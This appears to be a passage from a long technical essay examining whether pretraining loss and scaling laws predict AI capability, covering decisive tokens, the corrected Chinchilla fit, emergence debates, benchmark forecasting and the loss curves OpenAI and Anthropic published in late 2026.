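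This does not extend to language modelling in general. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) reports that lower perplexity on short texts consistently goes with better results on short tasks. Fang's key tokens also lose their advantage on short texts. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) tested them on short chains of reasoning with Gemma-3 4B, a small Google model. Ordinary perplexity predicted which styles of reasoning worked well with a rank correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.60 and 0.62 for the key-token versions. A token can depend on something 10,000 words earlier without affecting whether the model succeeds, and the decisive step in a short proof may depend only on the line before it.

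The 10% figure also depends on the threshold chosen. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) found that, in almost every setting, doubling the available context made more than 40% of tokens at least slightly easier to predict.

### Rare in the text, or few in the answer

Amodei described the important tokens as rare. The tokens in these experiments are few within an answer, but most of them are common in general. Of Lin's critical tokens, 78 of the 100 in school problems and 84 of the 100 in competition problems were numbers, operators, punctuation marks or function words (such as "the" and "of"). Wang's forking tokens are everyday connecting words. All of these appear constantly in pretraining data, so unfamiliarity with them doesn't explain why a model chooses badly.

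As in the 1,000-token program, having only a few decisive tokens in an answer makes an improvement on them hard to see in the average but does little harm to training. The argument holds only if the model seldom sees text in which this kind of choice comes up and the writer gets it right. That is implausible for school algebra but quite plausible for research mathematics or the design of large software systems, since few people do such work and they rarely write down why they rejected the alternatives. Even then, the main problem would be a shortage of examples, and giving more weight to the same tokens in the same text could only partly make up for it.

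### Spread-out failures and repair

Every failed answer can contain a fatal token even if no position is especially dangerous. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of a fatal slip at each token. It would succeed 37% of the time on answers of 1,000 tokens, and about once in 22,000 attempts on answers of 10,000. Lin's method would find a fatal token in every failed answer, but that token could be anywhere. The average loss would be a fairly good guide to such a model's success, because an improvement at any position helps equally. Zhao's measurements place real answers somewhere between this case and one in which a handful of tokens decide whether the answer succeeds.

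Wrong answers also tend to have higher uncertainty overall. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared correct and incorrect answers to the same questions and found more token-level uncertainty in the incorrect ones in all 12 comparisons, with a clear difference in 10. This could mean that failed answers have many weak points, or that uncertainty rises after a model makes a mistake.

A wrong token doesn't always ruin the answer. In 32 of Lin's school problems and 31 of the competition problems, the critical token came after the marked mistake, so the model could still sometimes reach the right answer after making an error. If a model repairs an error 80% of the time, an error that would have lowered its success rate by 100 percentage points lowers it by only 20. Llama-3-8B was a base model with no RL, and models that RL has trained to reason at length may well repair more of their errors.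 Even so, a model has to produce a token that starts the repair, and "wait" was among the most uncertain tokens in Wang's study.

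## Whether scaling laws describe a gap or a barrier

The third premise is that larger models and more data would still leave decisive tokens too poorly predicted. Testing this requires knowing how prediction improves with scale. A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives the loss as a function of model size, data or computing power. It can be used to estimate how much more of these each further improvement would require. The formula also contains a constant that no amount of scale removes, but this constant is not necessarily the barrier that Amodei's argument depends on.

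### The formula and the price of an improvement

For the best-known scaling law, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They fitted the final losses with

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *L* is the loss in nats per token, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss of an ideal predictor, which should equal the entropy of the text. *A*/*N*^α is the extra loss from having only *N* parameters, and *B*/*D*^β is the extra loss from training for a limited time on a limited sample. Together, these two terms are the reducible loss. *E*, *A*, *B*, α and β come from the fit.

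Hoffmann and colleagues studied how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more data. They tested their formula by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher, a model four times its size trained with the same compute, and the formula became known as the Chinchilla law.

The published constants were wrong, though. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the training runs from the positions and colours of points in a published chart and fitted the formula again. Hoffmann's team had averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them, which made their fitting program stop too early. The corrected fit is

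*L* = 1.8172 + 482.01/*N*^0.3478 + 2085.43/*D*^0.3658

To halve the reducible loss, a developer can halve each of its two terms. Halving the first takes 2^(1/0.3478), or 7.3, times as many parameters. Halving the second takes 2^(1/0.3658), or 6.7, times as many tokens. Training compute is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, so the bill rises by a factor of 7.3 × 6.7, which is about 49. Starting from Chinchilla, the corrected fit gives these figures:

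| | Chinchilla | Reducible loss halved | Halved twice | Halved three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 514 billion | 3.8 trillion | 28 trillion |
| Training tokens | 1.4 trillion | 9.3 trillion | 62 trillion | 412 trillion |
| Compute (Chinchilla = 1) | 1 | 49 | 2,400 | 116,000 |
| Reducible loss (nats) | 0.157 | 0.078 | 0.039 | 0.020 |
| Total loss (nats) | 1.974 | 1.896 | 1.856 | 1.837 |

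Under this formula, the reducible loss never stops falling, and each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of what remains. But further reductions soon require enormous amounts of compute. Halving the reducible loss twice would take about 1.4 × 10²⁷ operations, somewhat more than GPT-5's pretraining would have used if it had kept up with the growth in compute across earlier GPT models. The total loss could never fall more than 8%, or 0.157 nats per token, below Chinchilla's. If the formula holds, that reduction has to account for everything a model of Chinchilla's size could still learn from prediction.

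### The floor is an extrapolation

The formula describes models that one laboratory had trained by 2022 on its own mixture of text. *E* is the value the curve would approach at infinite scale, so no run in the data comes close to measuring it.

The compute needed to halve the reducible loss depends only moderately on the fit. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula to a different collection of web text, constraining the two exponents to be equal, and got 0.353. At that value, halving the reducible loss takes 51 times the compute, compared with 88 times under Hoffmann's original constants. Hoffmann's value for *E* is 1.6934, which would leave Chinchilla with a reducible loss of 0.227 nats instead of 0.157. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that Hoffmann's advice on dividing compute holds up well, but that advice doesn't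 depend on *E*.

Predictions far beyond the data are much less certain. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) fitted the formula to four published sets of training runs in the standard way, then searched for other constants that matched the runs at least as well. At 300 times the largest compute in the data, the fits differed by factors of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach a given loss. Some of that spread arises because the standard method often misses the best fit. But in a synthetic example, two fits within 1% of the best possible one still differed by a factor of 75. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (Li and Maddison, 2026) fitted the formula to only the lower-compute runs in Hoffmann's data. The formula predicted the higher-compute runs, which used up to 50 times more compute, noticeably worse than it had described them when they were part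 of the fit.

The estimated floor also depends on the choice of formula. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted two formulas to the same models of program code. The Chinchilla formula gave a substantial floor, and a rival called Farseer gave one near zero. The paper defends the lower floor by arguing that a long enough stretch of code is usually unique, so only one continuation ever follows it. That is true within any finite collection of code, but the programmer could have written something else, so a new program would still be partly unpredictable.

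*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) extrapolated from publicly released models and estimated a minimum loss of 0.593 bits per byte of text. The best model it measured, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Base, reached 0.638. If the extrapolation is accurate, that model's loss could be reduced by at most about 7%.

### What would count as a gap or a barrier

*E* averages the entropy of every token, so even an exact value of *E* would not reveal the kind of barrier Amodei had in mind. When the preceding code determines which comparison sign comes next, that sign has an entropy of zero, however large *E* is.

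The floor matters for tasks whose answers the context does not determine. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) points out that if a business needs a loss below a task's floor, no combination of scale and added context will achieve it. The paper recommends redefining the task so that people keep doing the subjective part. The floor is a barrier, but a person with only the same information would face it too.

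For everything else, the evidence for a quantitative gap would differ from the evidence for a qualitative barrier. More of the same training would close a gap but would not overcome a barrier.

- *Quantitative gap.* The loss on the task's decisive tokens keeps falling as models grow, and a new, larger model lands where the smaller ones predicted. If the larger model does the task as well as skilled people, that proves the claim.
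- *Qualitative barrier.* The loss on decisive tokens levels off above their entropy while the average loss keeps falling, over a wide range of compute and with plenty of examples of the choice in the data.

No number of failures at a task can confirm a barrier, because a larger model might succeed, and a single success would refute it. The case for a barrier therefore has to rest on flat scaling curves or on a mathematical proof that a type of network cannot do the task.

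A gap can also be too wide to close in practice. In the 1,000-token program, the probability at each decisive token had to rise from 0.5 to 0.95, so the loss on those tokens had to fall by a factor of 13.5. If it fell only as fast as the average reducible loss does in the corrected fit, that reduction would take about 2.2 million times the compute. It would also take far more text, which may not exist for some kinds of work. A developer who ran out of money or text partway would see a plateau and could reasonably call it a barrier.

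### Skills learned in order of use

That calculation assumes that the loss on decisive tokens falls at the average rate, but it may instead drop suddenly when the model learns a particular skill. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) suppose that prediction draws on many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, called quanta. A model either has a quantum or lacks it, and it acquires the quanta in order of how often they help to predict a token. The share of tokens that the *k*-th quantum helps to predict follows a power law, proportional to 1/*k*^(α+1).

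Suppose the loss on a token is high while the model lacks the relevant quantum and low once it has it. A model with the first *n* quanta then pays the higher price only on tokens that need one of the others. Adding up the frequencies of all the missing quanta gives

average loss ≈ low loss + constant × 1/*n*^α

This has the same shape as the Chinchilla law, a constant floor plus a power-law term. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, *n* grows in proportion to model size. If a model needs a fixed number of examples to learn a quantum, a quantum that is a thousand times rarer takes a thousand times as much data. The smooth curve is then the sum of many sudden gains, each too small to show up in the average.

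If this is right, Amodei was correct about the order in which models learn but wrong about a barrier. Models would learn skills in order of how often they help to predict text, regardless of their importance. They would learn a skill that matters enormously in research but rarely helps prediction very late, but they would still learn it if the data contained enough examples. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), which builds on the same model, notes that repeating the same text does not create new rare skills.

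Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on artificial data. Each input had 100 random bits and a marker for one of 500 subtasks, and each subtask required the network to work out whether three particular bits added up to an odd or even number. The most common subtask came up about 6,000 times as often as the rarest. Overall loss fell smoothly as they added parameters or data, while performance on each subtask jumped from guessing to success. The networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency.

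The pattern was less clear in real text. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of the Pythia models on about 10 million tokens. On a few tokens the loss dropped sharply at one model size, but on most it improved at several sizes. That could mean that most tokens draw on several quanta, or that no separate quanta exist. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. Tokens with a loss near zero were the most common but contributed little to the average loss, which came mainly from tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits, meaning that the model gave them a probability between 1 in 32 and about 1 in 1,000. This supports the part of the first premise that says the hardest tokens to guess dominate the average, though much of their loss may be irreducible.

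"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" looks for quanta inside the smallest Pythia model by grouping 10,000 tokens according to how similar their gradients are. Some groups corresponded to a recognisable skill, such as continuing a numbered sequence. Group sizes fell off with an exponent of 1.24 (with an estimated uncertainty of at least 0.2), compared with 1.08 predicted from the loss curve.

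The model's predictions about data have held up less well. If the exponent for parameters is α, the exponent for data should be α/(α + 1). In Hoffmann's original fit, the data exponent was 0.285, fairly close to the predicted 0.253. In the corrected fit, it is 0.366, while the model predicts only 0.258. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the model also usually underestimates how quickly the loss falls with training steps. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* explains scaling differently, starting from the rate at which extra context reduces uncertainty about the next token. A smooth power law is therefore weak evidence that quanta exist, and the claim that rare skills are learned late rather than never is a plausible hypothesis.

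### Sudden jumps in test scores

Lower loss is of little use unless models also get better at tasks. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues documented tasks on which larger models did well although smaller ones had shown little sign of progress, and they called these abilities emergent. If abilities really appear without warning, researchers can't use a falling loss to predict which tasks the next model will manage.

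The main reply came from Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues in 2023. They argued that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score the tests. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right, and suppose the model's probability for each correct token rises steadily:

| Probability of each correct token | Loss per token (nats) | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
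| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 2.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 90% |

The score stays close to zero and then rises sharply, even though the predictions improve gradually. A score that gave credit for each correct token would also rise gradually. Using too few test questions has a similar effect, because a model with a 0.1% success rate will usually score zero on a 100-question test.

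This reply supports the case for a gap in the same way as Amodei's remark about addition. But the harsh score is often the one people care about. A program with nine of its ten decisive tokens right still crashes, and a developer who can't measure the probabilities of those ten tokens can't tell in advance when the model will start writing programs that work.

The dispute is not over. The Apple study *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) mentions both the scoring explanation and other researchers' finding that some abilities appear only once the pretraining loss drops below a threshold. Both could be true, but of different tasks.

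In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced a further difficulty with multiple-choice tests across five model families and twelve benchmarks. They started with the log-probability a model gives the correct choice, out of everything it could have written. They then rescaled the probabilities so that the available choices add up to 100%, and marked the question right if the correct choice had the highest probability. At each stage, they checked how closely each question's result followed training compute.

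On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation between performance and compute was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions before rescaling, but for only 40% afterward. Marking the answers right or wrong weakened the relationship further. The correlation falls because these later measures also depend on the probabilities the model gives to the wrong choices. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the correct choice from 1% to 2%, while its probability for one wrong choice rises from 0.5% to 3%. Its loss on the correct answer improves, but it now gets the question wrong. Forecasting the score therefore requires predicting the probabilities of the wrong answers as well.

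A benchmark score can be only weakly linked to loss while the model is still learning what the questions test. Because the link is weak, a loss curve alone is a poor way to forecast a particular score.

### Predicting accuracy from compute

Krajewski and colleagues at Apple skipped the loss and fitted accuracy directly to training compute. They ran 130 experiments, with models of up to 17 billion parameters and up to 350 billion tokens, and used twelve benchmarks covering general knowledge, reasoning, school maths and programming. For a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, they found that

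−log *Q* = *A*/*C*^α

described the results well. *Q* is the share of questions the model gets right, after a correction for guessing on multiple-choice tests, and *C* is the training compute. *A* and α are constants for each benchmark. On this formula every halving of −log *Q* costs the same factor of compute. If a certain factor takes a model from 50% to 71%, the same factor again takes it to 84%, and then to 92%.

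They fitted the constants on runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and predicted runs up to 6.7 times larger. The predictions were off by 2 percentage points on average, and the largest error was 5.6 points, on a set of school maths word problems called GSM8K. They report that this beats the usual two-stage method, which predicts the loss from compute and then accuracy from the loss, because the errors of the two stages compound.

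In the 1,000-token program, the total loss on the five decisive tokens equaled minus the log of the chance of success. If benchmark accuracy behaves roughly like such a chance, the Apple result amounts to a power law for the loss on decisive tokens. A quantitative gap would produce this pattern, including the accurate extrapolation from smaller models to larger ones. The match is loose because accuracy averages over easy and hard questions, and a model that always picks its most likely token can succeed without giving that token a probability near 1.

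This is fairly good evidence against a barrier on school-level questions and short programs, but not on much else. Krajewski and colleagues assume that a model with unlimited compute would answer everything correctly (an appendix allows for mislabelled questions), so their formula has no floor, and the fit can't prove that accuracy has no ceiling below 100%. They also excluded any run that scored within 5 points of guessing, so the method can't be used on tasks where models still score near chance, which are the tasks Amodei's argument is about. The prediction also covers only a factor of 6.7 in compute, while halving the reducible loss takes a factor of 49.

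According to Krajewski and colleagues, before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI predicted the model's average log pass rate on a set of programming problems from models that had used as little as a thousandth of the compute. The average followed the trend, but on some problems larger models did worse than smaller ones.

### A loss that slows while ranking improves

Yan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?*, raise the possibility that the loss itself is the wrong quantity to extrapolate. They start from reports that the loss of very large models falls more slowly than a power law predicts. For each token they count how many other tokens the model rated above the correct one. The count is 0 if the correct token came top and 1 if it came second. They then group the tokens by this count and split the loss exactly into three parts:

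loss = error-entropy + self-alignment − confidence

Error-entropy is the entropy of the rank counts, and it is low when the correct token nearly always has the same rank. Self-alignment measures the mismatch between how often each rank occurs and the typical probability, after rescaling, that the model gives to correct tokens at that rank. Confidence is the logarithm of the sum of those typical probabilities before rescaling.

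Suppose the correct token ranks first 80% of the time, with a typical probability of 0.7, and second 20% of the time, with a typical probability of 0.2. The loss is 0.61 nats. Error-entropy accounts for 0.50 of this and self-alignment for almost nothing. Confidence is the logarithm of the two probabilities' sum, 0.9, which is −0.11. It is subtracted, so it adds the remaining 0.11.

Yan and colleagues measured the three parts of the loss in 32 models, spanning five orders of magnitude in size, on text from Wikipedia, the web and GitHub. They conclude that only error-entropy follows a power law. It makes up a smaller share of the loss as models grow, so the parts that do not scale would limit how far the total can fall. If so, the loss could level off while models still got better at ranking the correct token first. The three premises imply the reverse, a plateau in which the loss keeps falling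 but ability stops improving.

The measurements support this only weakly. With all the models pooled, a power law explained slightly more of the variation in error-entropy than in the ordinary loss: 86% versus 84% on Wikipedia, 90% versus 87% on web text, and 72% versus 67% on GitHub. Confidence looked random across the pooled models, but within the Pythia family a power law explained 70% to 84% of its variation. A floor such as *E* would also make the total loss fall more slowly at large sizes, so the decomposition isn't needed to explain the slowdown.

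Error-entropy has its own problems as a measure of ability. It would be zero for a model that always ranked the correct token second. It also averages over all tokens, so an improvement at five decisive tokens in a thousand would be as hard to detect from error-entropy as from the loss.

### Low loss with wrong answers

When OpenAI's Pachocki proposed perplexity as a common measure of AI models, the news site PYMNTS reported Google DeepMind researchers' objection that a low score does not prove accuracy. The DeepMind paper *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) makes that case with a proof and two sets of experiments.

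The proof concerns the simple task of copying a string of zeros and ones. It builds on an earlier theorem that, in transformers with the usual ways of marking positions, changing a single symbol affects the output probabilities less and less as the input gets longer. So a model that confidently copies very long rows of zeros will also write only zeros when the last digit of the row is a one, and get that one digit wrong. If the string has 10,000 digits and the model gave the correct last digit a probability of one in a thousand, the loss on that digit is 6.9 nats, but it raises the average loss by only 0.0007 nats.

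They checked this with a small transformer they trained on strings of up to 16 digits, and with Gemma 3 4B, a general model from Google. As the strings got longer, the probability of copying the final one fell sharply, while the average losses on the right and wrong copies got closer. The results for Gemma were noisier.

The copying limit is a barrier, because no transformer of this type can copy strings of every length. The limit comes from the network's architecture, so changing the training objective, whether by giving the last digit more weight or by switching to RL, would not remove it. It is the kind of architectural fault that Amodei thought was a more likely cause of a plateau. The proof doesn't set a length at which every model must fail, so a better model could still copy longer strings.

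Veličković and colleagues also examine confidence, which can make loss and accuracy rank models differently even when there is only one answer to give. Suppose one model answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly and gives each of its answers a probability of 99%, for an average loss of 0.93 nats. Another answers 70% correctly and gives each of its answers a probability of 70%, for a loss of 0.61. The less accurate model has the lower loss because cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

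To see how often this happens, they trained a transformer to judge whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones, and saved a copy every 100 steps. On new strings of up to 16 digits, the length it had trained on, copies with lower loss tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of −0.94. On 128-digit strings, copies with higher loss tended to be more accurate, and the most accurate copy had one of the worst losses. Studies of scaling laws usually measure loss on held-out text similar to the training data, which is like testing on the short strings. Research on a problem nobody has written about may be more like testing on the long strings.

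## What the loss curves of OpenAI and Anthropic show

In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published the pretraining losses of their models, which AI companies normally keep secret. OpenAI's Pachocki published first, on 22 November, because he wanted developers to agree on limits to development based partly on loss. Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December with its figures and several objections to the plan. The two sets of figures run from early 2023 to November 2026 and include unreleased models.

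### OpenAI's curve

OpenAI measures the loss on its own internal code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the test set as a fixed snapshot that the company keeps out of training. Public text is less suitable, because it may have ended up in the training data, and a model that has memorised the test will seem to predict better. Notes on one of the models, titled *GPT 4.5*, quote OpenAI researchers who call the codebase their best held-out test and joke that "a model is its monorepo loss". (A monorepo is a single store for all of a company's code.)

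Pachocki gave approximate losses for a few models and the abilities he associates with them. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese press report on Kaplan's reply, gives more exact losses for other models.

| OpenAI model | Loss (nats per token) | Ability Pachocki links to this level |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
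| GPT-4o | 0.904 | |
| o1 | 0.904 | |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | |
| o3 | 0.902 | |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | New results on open problems in mathematics (at about 0.76) |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | |

The geometric average of the probability of the correct token rises from 37% at the top of the table to 48% at the bottom. Pachocki adds that strong abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics emerged once losses fell below 0.8.

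Pachocki gives step-by-step reasoning as an example of an ability that pretraining created and later training drew out. GPT-4 could already use it well, so OpenAI trained for it specifically, which produced the company's reasoning models. But Pachocki matched abilities to losses after the fact, and he concedes that nobody could have predicted which ability would appear at which loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, makes the same point more bluntly in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes.

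Pachocki also lists four weaknesses of the measure. Companies test on different text and train on different mixtures of data, so their losses are hard to compare. The loss doesn't correspond directly to any task people care about. It leaves out gains made after pretraining, especially those from chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Finally, the floor of the loss is unknown.

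### Three flat years and a steep fall

OpenAI's loss curve is flat from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-5.2, except for GPT-4.5, which reached a clearly lower loss partway through this period. Without GPT-4.5, the curve would have suggested that prediction was close to its floor. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, a blog post by tmychow, estimates that GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute, and finds that its benchmark results matched or beat what would be expected from the extra compute. The post also estimates that models of GPT-4o's generation were four to eight times smaller than GPT-4. So OpenAI was probably using better methods to reach the same loss with smaller models, which looks like no progress on a chart of loss by date.

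According to Mowshowitz, the loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3, and GPT-5.5's loss was about the same as GPT-4.5's. By November 2026 OpenAI had an unreleased model with a loss 0.17 nats below o3's, about twice the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Pachocki attributes the steep fall mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to AI systems automating the work.

Someone using a scaling law could easily have estimated too high a floor. In the corrected Chinchilla fit, ten times the compute removes about a third of the reducible loss. The loss fell by about 0.034 nats from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. If that was a third of GPT-4's reducible loss, the total was only about 0.10 nats, and the floor was around 0.81. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss is well below that. The error isn't surprising, because the Chinchilla constants come from other models and other text, and OpenAI changed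 its methods in the meantime. But it suggests that a few points on such a curve aren't enough to infer a floor.

### Whether the shape is an artefact

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who has written about AI scaling, worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve comes from how the company measured it. Mowshowitz, who reports Ord's concern, thinks this is unlikely but possible, because OpenAI admits that it has little held-out text.

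The small size of the test set alone probably can't explain the fall. If the set had 100,000 tokens and per-token losses had a standard deviation of 2 nats (both numbers are invented), the random error in the average would be about 0.006 nats. The error could be several times larger if tokens in the same file tend to be hard or easy together. An error of that size makes the difference of 0.002 between o1 and o3 meaningless, but it is still much smaller than the fall of 0.17.

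The contents of the test set are a bigger concern. Pachocki notes that loss on code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given the text OpenAI trained them on. Recent models could have the opposite problem. If OpenAI has added more code to its training data, the loss on code will have fallen faster than the loss on other text, and the curve will exaggerate the general improvement. Raschka mentions the share of code in the training mix as one of the unglamorous choices that may still bring companies gains. OpenAI's own models may also have written some of the code in the snapshot, and later models would probably predict that code more easily.

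A change of tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, could have hidden progress during the flat years. OpenAI adopted a new tokenizer with a larger vocabulary for GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for this. If a model's total loss on a file is 900 nats and the old tokenizer divides the file into 1,000 tokens, the loss is 0.90 per token. If the new tokenizer divides the same file into 950 tokens, the loss is 0.947 per token, although the model predicts the text equally well. A 5% change in the number of tokens would therefore change the loss per token by more than the whole difference between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, suggests that companies report bits per byte instead, which divides the total loss by the length of the text and so doesn't depend on the tokenizer.

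With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested the base model of its MAI-2 on OpenAI's code and got a loss of 0.819, which Suleyman says is in the same range as the loss of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The two companies use the same tokenizer, so he considers the figures directly comparable. Unless OpenAI's code was also in Microsoft's training data, this result makes it less likely that OpenAI's losses fell because the code had leaked into OpenAI's training data. It provides no check on the further fall from 0.82 to 0.73.

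Anthropic's losses provide a second check, because the company measured them on different text. 机器之心 gives these figures from Kaplan's charts:

| Claude model | Date | Loss (Anthropic's units) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | October 2024 | 0.279 | 132.9 |
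| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's warning that each company uses its own data and units, so readers can compare only the shapes of the curves. Anthropic's far lower losses therefore don't show that its models predict text better than OpenAI's. Both companies' losses held steady from mid-2024 to early 2025, apart from GPT-4.5, and both fell quickly in 2026. An error peculiar to OpenAI's code would not produce the same pattern at Anthropic. But if both companies shifted their training data towards code, and Anthropic's test text also contains a lot of code, both curves could exaggerate the improvement.

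Developers can also change the loss without making the finished system any better or worse. Kaplan's examples include how a developer shrinks the training steps near the end of a run, and a mismatch between the format of the test text and that of the training text. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. It gives some tokens in the test a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite. Choices like these make a model look less capable than it is, so they could help explain a flat stretch in the loss. They could explain the fall only if both companies had made such choices for years and then stopped.

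The prediction losses of both companies' models very probably fell in 2026 and had not reached their floor. It is much less certain how much of the fall in OpenAI's loss reflects better prediction of text in general.

### More capability at the same loss

The scores in the table come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI built the original index to combine many benchmarks into one number, using a statistical method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

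The three Sonnet models have the same pretraining loss, but the last scores 10.5 points higher than the first. Scores vary more among OpenAI's three models with a loss of about 0.90, where GPT-4o scores 127, o1 scores 142.5 and o3 scores 149. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than any of them but scores 137, below both o1 and o3. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (IT之家 and 凤凰网科技, 2026) reports the same OpenAI scores.

Some of these differences are too small to interpret. Epoch AI scores GPT-4o at 128.8 on the public index, with a confidence interval from 124.2 to 130.7. If Anthropic's version is about as precise, the 3-point gain from Claude 3.5 to 3.6 Sonnet could be due to chance. The 15.5-point gain from GPT-4o to o1 is much less likely to be.

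GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss to three decimal places, which would be expected if OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o's base model. The three Sonnets may share a base model too. If both companies reused their base models, each ran a rough experiment that kept pretraining the same and changed only what came afterwards. The flat loss then can't show whether prediction had stalled, because neither company had tried to lower it between those models.

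The experiment is rough because o1 and o3 went through RL after pretraining to learn to reason at length, and they also use much more computation on each answer than GPT-4o does. The index measures the finished system with that extra computation, while the loss measures how well the base model immediately predicts each next token. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which made the larger of the two gains among the Sonnets, was also the first Claude model that could reason at length before answering. The scores don't show how much the RL training and the extra computation each contributed.

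These results can't show whether RL draws out abilities the base model already has, as Pachocki holds, or adds new ones, as Kaplan implies. Developers measure the loss before RL begins, so it is the same in either case. Answering this requires controlled studies that compare a base model with its RL-trained version.

The wider industry shows the same pattern over a longer period. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the public index grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Epoch notes that the speedup roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and a growing focus on RL. OpenAI's loss was nearly flat for most of that time.

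### What a lower loss brought

Kaplan uses GPT-4.5 to show that loss can rank models wrongly, since it has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score. GPT-4o is a better comparison for the plateau question, because neither it nor GPT-4.5 reasons at length before answering. GPT-4.5's loss is 0.028 nats lower than GPT-4o's, and its score is 10 points higher. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 nine months later and had probably improved the later training stages too, so pretraining may not account for the whole gain. Still, this is the clearest sign in the published figures that a lower loss brought more capability without long reasoning.

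In his reply, Kaplan acknowledges OpenAI's finding that models can do more tasks without a chain of thought as their loss falls. Longer reasoning at answer time can't explain this progress, although RL may have contributed to it.

Pachocki's main example is mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and it began getting important results when it switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76. Mowshowitz accepts this account but doesn't think it proves that the lower loss caused the results, since nearly everything about the models was improving at the same time.

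According to an analysis by METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, OpenAI's loss has fallen about 4 to 10 times faster since early 2026, but the capability index has not sped up to the same degree, 机器之心 reports. If a lower loss were the main source of capability, the faster fall should have brought a similar jump in capability.

In a rough check using the scores from Kaplan's charts, the index rose by about 3.6 points for each 0.01-nat drop in loss from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, it rose by 27.4 points while the loss fell by 0.141 nats, or about 1.9 points for each 0.01-nat drop. OpenAI presumably kept improving its RL during the second period, so pretraining alone probably contributed even less.

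These figures don't fit well with Pachocki's expectation that smaller gains in loss will bring larger leaps in intelligence as loss nears its floor. They fit better with a mild form of Amodei's worry, that much of the recent fall in loss came from tokens that matter little. But the comparison uses only four models, and there are other possible explanations. A training mix with more code would lower the loss on OpenAI's code without raising broad ability as much. Ten points near the top of the index may represent a bigger improvement than ten points lower down. Anthropic also tested OpenAI's models at public settings but Claude at its best internal settings, so the score of 176.4 may understate GPT-6.2 Astra's ability.

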